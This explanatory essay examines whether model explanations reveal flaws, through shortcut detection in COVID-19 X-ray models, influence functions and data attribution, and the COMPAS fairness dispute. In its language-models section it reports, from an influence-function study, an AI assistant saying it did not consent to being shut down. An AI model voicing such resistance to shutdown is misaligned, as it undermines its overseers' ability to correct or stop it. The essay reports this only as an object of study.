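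DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, relied more heavily on explanations. Several published models for detecting COVID-19 had learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so they could use any difference between the sources to tell positive from negative. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this set-up with 408 positive X-rays, mostly copied from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

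Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, image edges and the patient's shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would recognize as signs of disease, but they also added or removed markers. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted with the markers, and the shift was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

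DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to explain a medical model before hospitals use it, because testing at another hospital may miss shortcuts that work in both places. For instance, their networks could recognize a patient's sex in X-rays from either source. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, a model could use sex to predict the disease and still pass the test. This is a good reason to look inside a model, but the saliency maps mainly suggested possible shortcuts. The swapping experiment was needed to show that the markers affected predictions.

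In all of these cases, researchers wanted the explanation. A patient with one wrong result would have had little chance of discovering that a metal token contributed to it. The problem was also widespread. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models.

Some shortcuts in these data have no location that a heat map could highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals.

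### A controlled test with planted shortcuts

Cases where an explanation exposed a shortcut can't show how often explanations fail, because shortcuts that nobody notices go unreported. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts themselves. Their models estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray, or recognized ten breeds of dog. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures for one category.

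They then verified that each model had learned the shortcut by adding the tag, stripes or blur to pictures the model had placed in other categories and counting how often its answer changed to the planted category. They counted a model as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time. They also trained non-faulty models for comparison, and these changed their answers less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

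They tested three kinds of explanation. Four feature attribution methods produced heat maps. Training-point ranking, a form of training-data attribution, listed the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. The third, TCAV, uses a concept activation vector to measure how much a category depends on a concept the user chooses.

To test for a hospital tag with TCAV, the user collects some pictures with tags and some without. At a chosen layer, the network represents each picture as a list of numbers. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the lists of the tagged pictures from the others, and its weights form the concept activation vector, v. This is the direction in which the internal representation becomes more "tagged". TCAV then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a category:

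S = ∇h · v

The gradient, ∇h, is how quickly the score rises as each number in the representation increases. If the representation has two numbers, the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the "tag" vector is (0.8, 0.6), then S is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, so more "tag" means a higher score. The TCAV score is the share of the category's pictures for which S is positive. A meaningless set of pictures also yields a vector, so Adebayo and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times for each concept and tested whether the result was statistically significant.

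Most methods could find a visible shortcut when the researchers knew what to look for. The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a similarity scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. The four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for faulty hand models given tagged X-rays. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, and training-point ranking put more tagged pictures near the top when the test picture was tagged. With the blurred background, the similarity for the hand models dropped to between 0.13 and 0.21, and TCAV did not detect the blur even when the researchers tested for it. The heat maps probably failed for much the same reason LIME's patches cannot explain a model that recognizes sepia.

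They also simulated a developer who does not suspect the shortcut and has only images without it. With TCAV, this developer would test medically sensible concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between sound and faulty models. Training-point ranking did not distinguish the models either.

The evidence on heat maps is less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. For three of the four methods, maps from faulty and sound models had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 on hand X-rays, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. Nearly identical maps would have given a developer no clue that a model was faulty. These maps did differ, but a developer would not know from the difference alone to look for a missing hospital tag.

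Heat maps also gave false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues showed tagged pictures to models without this flaw, the maps still tended to highlight the tag, although adding it hardly ever changed the models' answers. The maps' similarity to the ideal map for a model that did rely on the tag was 0.46 to 0.61 for hands and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. A highlighted tag therefore does not prove that the model relied on it. Lapuschkin and DeGrave guarded against this mistake by altering the pictures, and TCAV did not raise these false alarms.

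### Could people spot the faulty models?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told a randomly chosen half about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw heat maps made with SmoothGrad, some saw TCAV scores or influential training pictures, and some saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

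| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had been warned about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been warned. The ratings suggest a slightly milder conclusion, because unwarned participants who saw heat maps or TCAV scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one. They became unsure about the faulty model, but a hospital that is unsure about a model might still use it.

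Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse classifier's shortcut even though nobody had suspected it. The tags were present in the pictures whose classifications they explained, and a copyright notice obviously has nothing to do with horses. Held-back pictures usually contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a developer will often be able to find a shortcut this way. Finding one is harder when it is faint or looks medically plausible, or when the developer happens to inspect pictures without it.

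### Clues that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a partly opposite result using a program in place of the human reader. They trained 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from, and tested it on explanations from the other 60 models. If the explanations contained no useful information, the classifier would be right about half the time.

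The shortcuts were a small square, a stripe and random noise, and the pictures came from two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The table shows the range of accuracy across the three shortcuts.

| Explanation | dSprites collection | 3dshapes collection |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training pictures | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

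On 3dshapes, the classifier identified a faulty model almost perfectly from heat maps, even for pictures that contained no shortcut and belonged to unaffected categories. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heat maps that would have alerted a person.

They also criticize the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. When they replaced ideal heat maps with pure noise, the score for detecting a known shortcut fell only from 1.000 to 0.965. Scores for different kinds of explanation also can't be compared, because each kind needs its own measure of similarity.

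These criticisms are fair. The experiment shows that heat maps can contain traces of a shortcut that people overlook, as they did with the padding around the aeroplanes. But it does not show that developers can find a shortcut they have never thought of, because the classifier had learned from dozens of models with the same shortcut it was tested on. A developer who could produce such models would already know what to look for.

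### Tests on newer vision models

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the finding that explanations are unreliable for finding shortcuts nobody suspects, although some newer methods do not require a person to guess the shortcut first. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) still describes identifying which shortcut a model has learned as challenging without group labels, which record whether the shortcut is present in each picture.

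*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) examined how to detect a shortcut that is absent from the test picture. It added a patch to the training pictures of a classifier that had to recognize sheep, then explained a prediction for a picture without the patch. Ordinary heat maps could not reveal the patch because they highlight only parts of the test picture. A method that traces a prediction back to regions of the training pictures did highlight it, and more strongly as the model came to depend on it. This suggests looking for unsuspected shortcuts in the training data, though a person must still recognize the highlighted region as a problem.

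SpRAy did less well under harder conditions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting models when data is scarce and almost every training picture fits the shortcut. Most of these methods need group labels, so Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with SpRAy. It worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few pictures broke the pattern, which is when a model is most likely to learn a shortcut. Corrections based on explanations still generally worked better than those without. The most consistent method generates slightly altered pictures that would change the model's decision and adds them to the training data.

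Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, neural networks that divide a picture into small patches, called tokens, and process them together. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes one token at a time to see how the prediction changes. In its experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, networks with the same design differed greatly in how much they relied on shortcuts, depending on how they were trained. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps where in a picture the shortcuts are, but it starts from sensitive attributes the user already knows about.

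Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, came closest to automating the search. They trained a second network to break a vision transformer's internal representation into thousands of features, many of which correspond to something a person can recognize. Their method then looks for features that are strongly connected to a category inside the transformer but rarely appear in pictures of that category from three collections. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the method found links between graffiti and freight cars and between bird feeders and hummingbirds, without anyone suggesting them beforehand.

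Earlier research had already reported both of these shortcuts, which makes the results more believable but does not show that the method can find new ones. Chen and colleagues did not plant shortcuts for this test, so it is unknown how many the method misses. A person still has to look at example pictures to work out what each feature represents.

The researchers had more success removing a shortcut they already knew about. In a standard test, a classifier has to recognize water birds when they are photographed on land. Switching off the features associated with only one kind of background raised its accuracy on these pictures from 48% to 71%, while its accuracy for land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%.

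## Tracing wrong predictions about children to the hospital's training data

A heat map can show which part of a picture affected a prediction, but not which training examples led the model to use that part. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) traced predictions to individual training examples. In one test, they deliberately created a gap in hospital records, which caused a model to make wrong predictions about children.

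Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression with 127 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The records came from *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates* (Strack, DeShazo and colleagues, 2014), which analyzed almost 70,000 hospital stays by people with diabetes. Koh and Liang used about 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals, and only 24 of these patients were children under ten. They then deleted the records of 20 children who had not returned and kept everyone else's.

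| Children under ten | Original data | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Returned within 30 days | 3 | 3 |
| Did not return | 21 | 1 |
| Share who returned | 12.5% | 75% |

The model trained on the remaining records misclassified many children in the test data. Reading the model did not reveal why, although logistic regression is relatively easy to read. The feature marking a patient as a child had an unremarkable weight, and 14 other features had larger ones. A weight shows how much a feature changes the prediction, but not how few patients it was learned from.

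Koh and Liang then picked a misclassified child at random and estimated how much each training patient had influenced that prediction. Each of the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned increased the error, and the one who had not returned reduced it.

### How an influence function works

The direct way to measure a patient's influence on a prediction is to delete the patient's record, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for every patient would mean retraining the model 20,000 times. An influence function estimates all the results using only the existing model.

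Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers it learns, and let L(z, θ) be its loss on example z, a measure that grows with its error. Training finds θ̂, the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples.

1. Give one example, z, a little extra weight ε. Training now minimizes the average loss plus ε L(z, θ).
2. See how the parameters move. At a minimum the slope is zero. The average loss has zero slope at θ̂, but the extra term has slope ε∇L(z, θ̂), so the parameters must shift by some amount Δ until the two slopes cancel. The Hessian, H, is a matrix that records how quickly the slope of the average loss changes as the parameters move. For a small shift, HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
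3. See how the loss on a test case t moves. It changes by its own gradient multiplied by Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on t:

I(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Deleting an example is the same as adding −1/n to its weight, so the estimated change in the test loss is −I(z, t)/n.

Suppose a regression predicts readmission (1 for yes, 0 for no) as 0.5 + θ × child, where "child" is 1 for children and 0 for adults, and training changes only θ. Of 100 patients in the training data, four are children, and three of those were readmitted. With a loss of ½(outcome − prediction)², the best θ is 0.25, so the model predicts 0.75 for every child. For a new child who is not readmitted, the loss is ½ × 0.75² ≈ 0.281.

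A child's gradient is the prediction minus the outcome. This is 0.75 for the new child, −0.25 for each training child who returned and 0.75 for the one who did not. An adult's gradient is zero, because θ does not affect predictions about adults. H is simply the share of children, 0.04. Deleting a child who returned should therefore change the loss on the new child by

(1/100) × 0.75 × (1/0.04) × (−0.25) = −0.047

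| Deleted patient | Estimated change in loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A child who returned | −0.047 | −0.059 |
| The child who did not return | +0.141 | +0.219 |
| An adult | 0 | 0 |

The estimates have the right signs but are too small, because the formula assumes a slight change and deleting one child in four is a large one. The example also shows why a few children can stand out so strongly. H is small when there are few children, and dividing by it makes each child's influence large. In Koh and Liang's model the adults had some influence too, because their records helped to set the weights of the features they shared with the children.

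### What changes for neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a single bowl and that training has reached the bottom. Logistic regression can meet both conditions, and when Koh and Liang tried it on handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of real retraining. A neural network's loss has many dips, and developers usually stop training before reaching the bottom of one. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that the approximated loss is bowl-shaped again. With damping, the estimates for a small image network had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes.

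That network had only 2,616 parameters. The Hessian has a row and a column for each parameter, so for a network with 50 million it would have 2,500 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by approximating only the product they needed, the inverse Hessian times the test gradient.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates often fail for larger networks. They ranked training examples by estimated influence and by the effect of retraining, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order. For a very small network trained on flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 with a penalty on large parameters during training and 0.51 without it. Widening a network's layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

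The accuracy also depended heavily on the test case. This is a problem for accountability, because a patient wants an explanation of one particular prediction. On ImageNet even the retraining results were noisy, so there may not always be a stable answer for the estimate to match. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments because the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

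### Language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their approximation, EK-FAC, treats layers separately and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices.

Grosse and colleagues also gave up the claim that the result predicts what retraining would do. Their estimates approximate a small adjustment to the finished model that changes the loss on a single example while keeping the parameters and other outputs nearly the same. EK-FAC matched this adjustment well, but they did not test how well the adjustment reflects what happens during training.

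In one example, an AI assistant replied that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay.

No single training passage could account for such a reply. On the scale Grosse and colleagues used, a score of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would make the reply about 2.7 times as likely. Across eight queries to the largest model, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. The readmission model's errors were traced to four children, but a language model's output usually has thousands of small causes. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the training text, and they studied the models before fine-tuning, the later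 training that turns them into assistants.

In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested whether high-ranking passages contain what the model needed to learn. They trained small language models with and without sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of both halves of a fact. They kept the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property.

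The best tracing results were 86% for constructions like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which a simple keyword search found every time. For facts, the best was 35%. Tracing a model's answer about the capital of France might lead to sentences that mentioned Paris but not France. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant, so counting them all as errors would be too harsh. But Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such results could lead to unwarranted blame.

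Checking an attribution properly means retraining the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), validating attributions by retraining took about 5,700 hours of computation on graphics processors. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues instead train the model slightly towards and away from its own output and measure which training texts it then predicts better or worse. They still call finding the most influential data a fundamental open problem.

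### Matching output to training text

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to search the training data for the model's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models whose training data is public. It finds the longest stretches of a reply that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows as many as ten documents that contain each. The tool can search 4.6 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) in about 4.5 seconds because it sorts every position in the data in advance, alphabetically by the text that starts there.

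Liu and colleagues caution that a match does not mean the document caused the reply. A reply can also draw on a document without repeating its words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in code broke the long matches into short ones that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

### Influential examples and biased data

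The four influential children's records were accurate, and a model for children needs them, so finding them did not show that the hospital data was biased. The evidence of bias was that 75% of the children in the training data had returned, compared with 12.5% in the original records. Koh and Liang knew this because they had deleted the missing records themselves. A hospital would have to compare its training data with its full admission records.

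Deleting the records of 20 children caused the problem, but the deleted records could not appear in the ranking. If Koh and Liang had deleted all 24 children's records, the ranking would have contained only adults. The formula can estimate the effect of adding a new child's record, but somebody must first suspect that children are missing and find such a record. In the controlled test with hand X-rays, ranking training pictures also did not help a developer who did not already suspect a problem.

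Counting the patients in each age group would have exposed this gap more easily. An influence ranking is more useful when nobody knows which group to count, provided the data include a few members of that group. Children can be very scarce. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, reviewed 180 public datasets and found that children made up less than 1% of the data.

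Researchers can measure the effect of a gap in training data by creating one and retraining the model. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) did this by training models on mostly young, evenly mixed or mostly elderly patients and testing them on a balanced set. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) removed increasing shares of a minority group from several datasets. In Adult, a standard collection of census records, one measure of the disparity between men and women barely moved when 80% of the group was removed, from 0.08 to 0.09, but rose to 0.21 when the whole group was removed. With groups defined by marital status, complete removal reduced the disparity from 0.36 to 0.29. Removing a group can therefore widen or narrow the disparity, so its absence alone doesn't show which way the model will err.

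Bias also usually concerns large groups, while an influence function assumes a small change to the data. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of a whole subpopulation. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) instead used statistics about the entire dataset, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web. A classifier labeled the apparent gender and ethnicity of people in the pictures, and the people it labeled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as expected.

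Girrbach and colleagues then calculated how often the pictures accompanying each of more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor", showed women rather than men. They compared these proportions with the associations learned by CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and with pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. A straight-line fit to the data predicted roughly 60–70% of the variation in the models' gender bias. This is strong evidence of a link, but they did not retrain the models on altered data to test whether it was causal. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with non-white people, a scarcity that may itself cause bias.

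In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared language models trained on 25 different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit brought the models' gender stereotyping closer to neutral on two tests, but moved their race scores in opposite directions. Leaving out any of the sources they examined increased stereotyping about physical appearance on one test. That result may be partly chance, because the same score varied by 19 percentage points in another set of models that differed only in their random seeds. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that fairness research still cannot predict which changes to the training data would produce the model people want.

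### Who can trace a prediction

To calculate influence, a person needs the trained model, its loss function and the training examples. The parents of a misclassified child would have none of these, and a hospital that bought its model from a company might not have the examples either. Liu and colleagues note that any provider with its full training data could offer a tool like theirs, but that the data is often proprietary. Public data can also disappear. LAION distributes web addresses rather than pictures, and by September 2022 Girrbach and colleagues could recover only 90.7% of the collection.

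A hospital has a good reason not to publish its training data, since an explanation that identified the four children would reveal other patients' records. It could still give access to an auditor bound to confidentiality. A list of influential examples from the developer would be a poor substitute. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claims. An auditor therefore needs enough access to try more than one method.

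## The COMPAS risk score and bias measured from outcomes alone

Outsiders rarely have the access needed to trace a prediction to its training data, but an outcome audit requires much less. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found a large racial disparity in a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, although the journalists had seen neither the score's formula nor the data behind it.

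COMPAS was developed by Northpointe, a company now called equivant. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that it grew out of years of sociological research and is not a machine learning model. It still raises the same questions as one because Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. One COMPAS score predicts whether a defendant will commit a new offence within two years. It runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

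ProPublica, an investigative news organization, published its audit in May 2016. It used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly use COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. The journalists kept only the people assessed before trial and searched public records for later arrests. They had at least two years of records for 7,214 people. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

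| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those rearrested (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not rearrested, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, because it was similar for both groups (64% for black defendants and 67% for white defendants). The figures are approximate because the journalists matched records by name and date of birth, and 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases contained an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports another important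 problem in the data.

The company, equivant, reanalyzed the same data, and its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company argued that a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups, because about 60% of the people who received one were rearrested, whatever their race.

### Two measures of fairness that conflict

The two sides used different definitions of fairness. Chouldechova (2017) states both precisely in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Let S be the score, s the threshold above which it counts as high, Y = 1 if the person reoffends, and b and w the two groups.

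- Predictive parity, the company's measure, requires P(Y = 1 | S > s, b) = P(Y = 1 | S > s, w). Of the people with a high score, the same share must reoffend in each group.
- Error rate balance, the journalists' measure, requires P(S > s | Y = 0, b) = P(S > s | Y = 0, w), and the same equality for low scores among people who reoffend. Of the people who do not reoffend, the same share must wrongly receive a high score in each group.

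Predictive parity requires that people classified as high risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Error rate balance requires that both groups have the same false positive rate among people who did not reoffend and the same false negative rate among people who did. Calibration, a related measure, requires that people with any given score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and met predictive parity at the threshold used in the audit and at higher ones, but that its error rates differed between the groups at all thresholds.

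This was not a peculiarity of COMPAS. If p is the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the invented example below, 50% of group A and 40% of group B reoffend. The last two columns show two ways of scoring group B.

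| | Group A | Group B, same predictive value as A | Group B, same error rates as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, scored high | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Reoffend, scored low | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend, scored high | 200 | 160 | 240 |
| Do not reoffend, scored low | 300 | 440 | 360 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% | 40% |

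When a high score means a 60% risk of reoffending in both groups, people who would not reoffend are more likely to receive a high score in group A than in group B. Raising group B's false positive rate to 40% removes that difference, but it wrongly gives high scores to 80 more people, and a high score in group B then means only a 50% risk. Lowering group A's false positive rate instead would also make the groups unequal on another measure.

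Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without a threshold. They required that scores be calibrated within each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Nearly meeting them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

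So both sides could be right about the numbers while disagreeing about which ones matter. A judge has reason to want a score of 7 to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the chance of wrongly getting a 7. Chouldechova shows how a higher chance of this error can lead to more punishment. If a medium or high score added ten months to a sentence, then at the error rates in Broward County, black defendants who do not reoffend would receive sentences about two months longer, on average, than white defendants who do not reoffend.

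Both measures also rely on arrests as a record of crime. An earlier study of another risk score, quoted by ProPublica, suggested that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and a score can still be perfectly calibrated to the recorded rates. An audit that treats the same arrests as the truth can't detect this, and an explanation of the formula wouldn't reveal it either, because the flaw is in the labels.

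### The case for auditing outcomes alone

Nobody had to explain COMPAS to discover that its errors fell unequally. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) report in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* that some researchers conclude fairness audits do not need explanations. This view has considerable merit.

The harm comes from the decisions. A man who spends months in jail because of a mistaken score is no better off if the formula looks reasonable. An audit of outcomes directly measures whether black defendants bear more of these mistakes. It needs only scores, outcomes and each person's group, so the company cannot block it by keeping the formula secret. Auditors can also apply the same test to judges who don't use a score, whose reasoning nobody can inspect directly either.

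The conflict between the two measures arises for any method of prediction, so seeing the whole COMPAS formula would not have settled which measure to prefer. Deck and colleagues add that when regulators mainly care about how decisions affect different groups, asking people to judge those effects from explanations may be unnecessary and even misleading.

Audits are less reliable for small groups, because a gap based on a handful of cases may be due to chance. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), replaces fixed cut-offs with statistical tests suited to each group's size and identifies groups too small to support any conclusion.

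### What caused the disparity

As with any outcome audit, the error rates did not show why the disparity arose. ProPublica looked for the cause with a regression that estimated how each characteristic affected the chance of a medium or high score. Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive such a score than white defendants of the same sex and age group with similar criminal records and the same later behaviour.

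Rudin and colleagues dispute what this shows. The regression sorted people into three broad age groups, so it treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. Race is correlated with age in the Broward data, and if COMPAS distinguishes ages more finely than the regression does, an effect of age can appear to be an effect of race.

They tested this by reconstructing part of the formula. According to the company's documentation, COMPAS multiplies age by a fixed weight and adds other terms, such as criminal history, to produce a raw score. If so, the lowest raw score at each age should belong to people with no criminal record, and those scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. Instead they formed a curve, falling by about 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.033 a year until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

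Rudin and colleagues then subtracted this age curve from everyone's score and trained several models to predict what was left. Adding race to the criminal history features reduced the best model's typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506. They infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for. They also found that a model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by the journalists' measure.

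Their reconstruction is also incomplete, because they had none of the answers about work, education or drug use. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remaining score, so COMPAS might depend on questions such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, which is close to asking about poverty. The company told ProPublica that its formula included education and employment, but did not share the calculations. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the 137 items researchers had described as inputs to the risk score are not used to predict risk, but nobody outside the company can check this.

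The remedy for the disparity depends on its cause. If the disparity came mostly from age, the issue would be whether courts should treat youth as a reason for detention. If it came from the job question, the company could delete that question.

### Eric Loomis and the secret score

A defendant also needs reasons that apply to him. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, the state accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A COMPAS report in his file rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

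Loomis argued that the secrecy of the formula violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The report listed 21 questions with the answers entered for him, including 12 previous arrests, but not how much each answer counted. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check those answers and use other information to argue that the score was wrong. It upheld the sentence, partly because the judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

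The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. Reports that include the score must warn judges that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. They must also warn that its developers intended it for the corrections department rather than for sentencing, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

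The court drew on the Broward audit, published seven weeks earlier, for the last warning, so the audit changed what judges across the state must read. But Loomis could not learn from a warning about a group whether his own score was too high, or which answer to dispute.

The judges also had trouble understanding COMPAS. Loomis had objected to the use of gender, and the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used it. The state thought that the program only compared men with men and women with women, while Loomis thought that being male raised his score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused to let the company file a brief.

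Checking the inputs helps, but it is a weak safeguard if nobody can recompute the score. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, whose COMPAS score for violence was 1, the lowest possible. This may have been a typing error, or the formula may have produced that score from correct data.

Rudin's list of three rules, which predicts about as well as COMPAS, would have avoided this problem. It predicts a new arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Loomis would have known which rule applied to him and could have disputed the count of his previous offences. Rudin and colleagues cite several other simple models that predict as well as black boxes on this task. The three rules would still face the conflict between fairness measures,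 and rules based on age and criminal record may well produce the same kind of disparity, so somebody would still need to audit them.

### Why a zero for race does not clear a model

One way to combine the two approaches is to use a feature attribution method to measure how much a model relies on race. A result of zero would not rule out bias, because other features can act as proxies for race.

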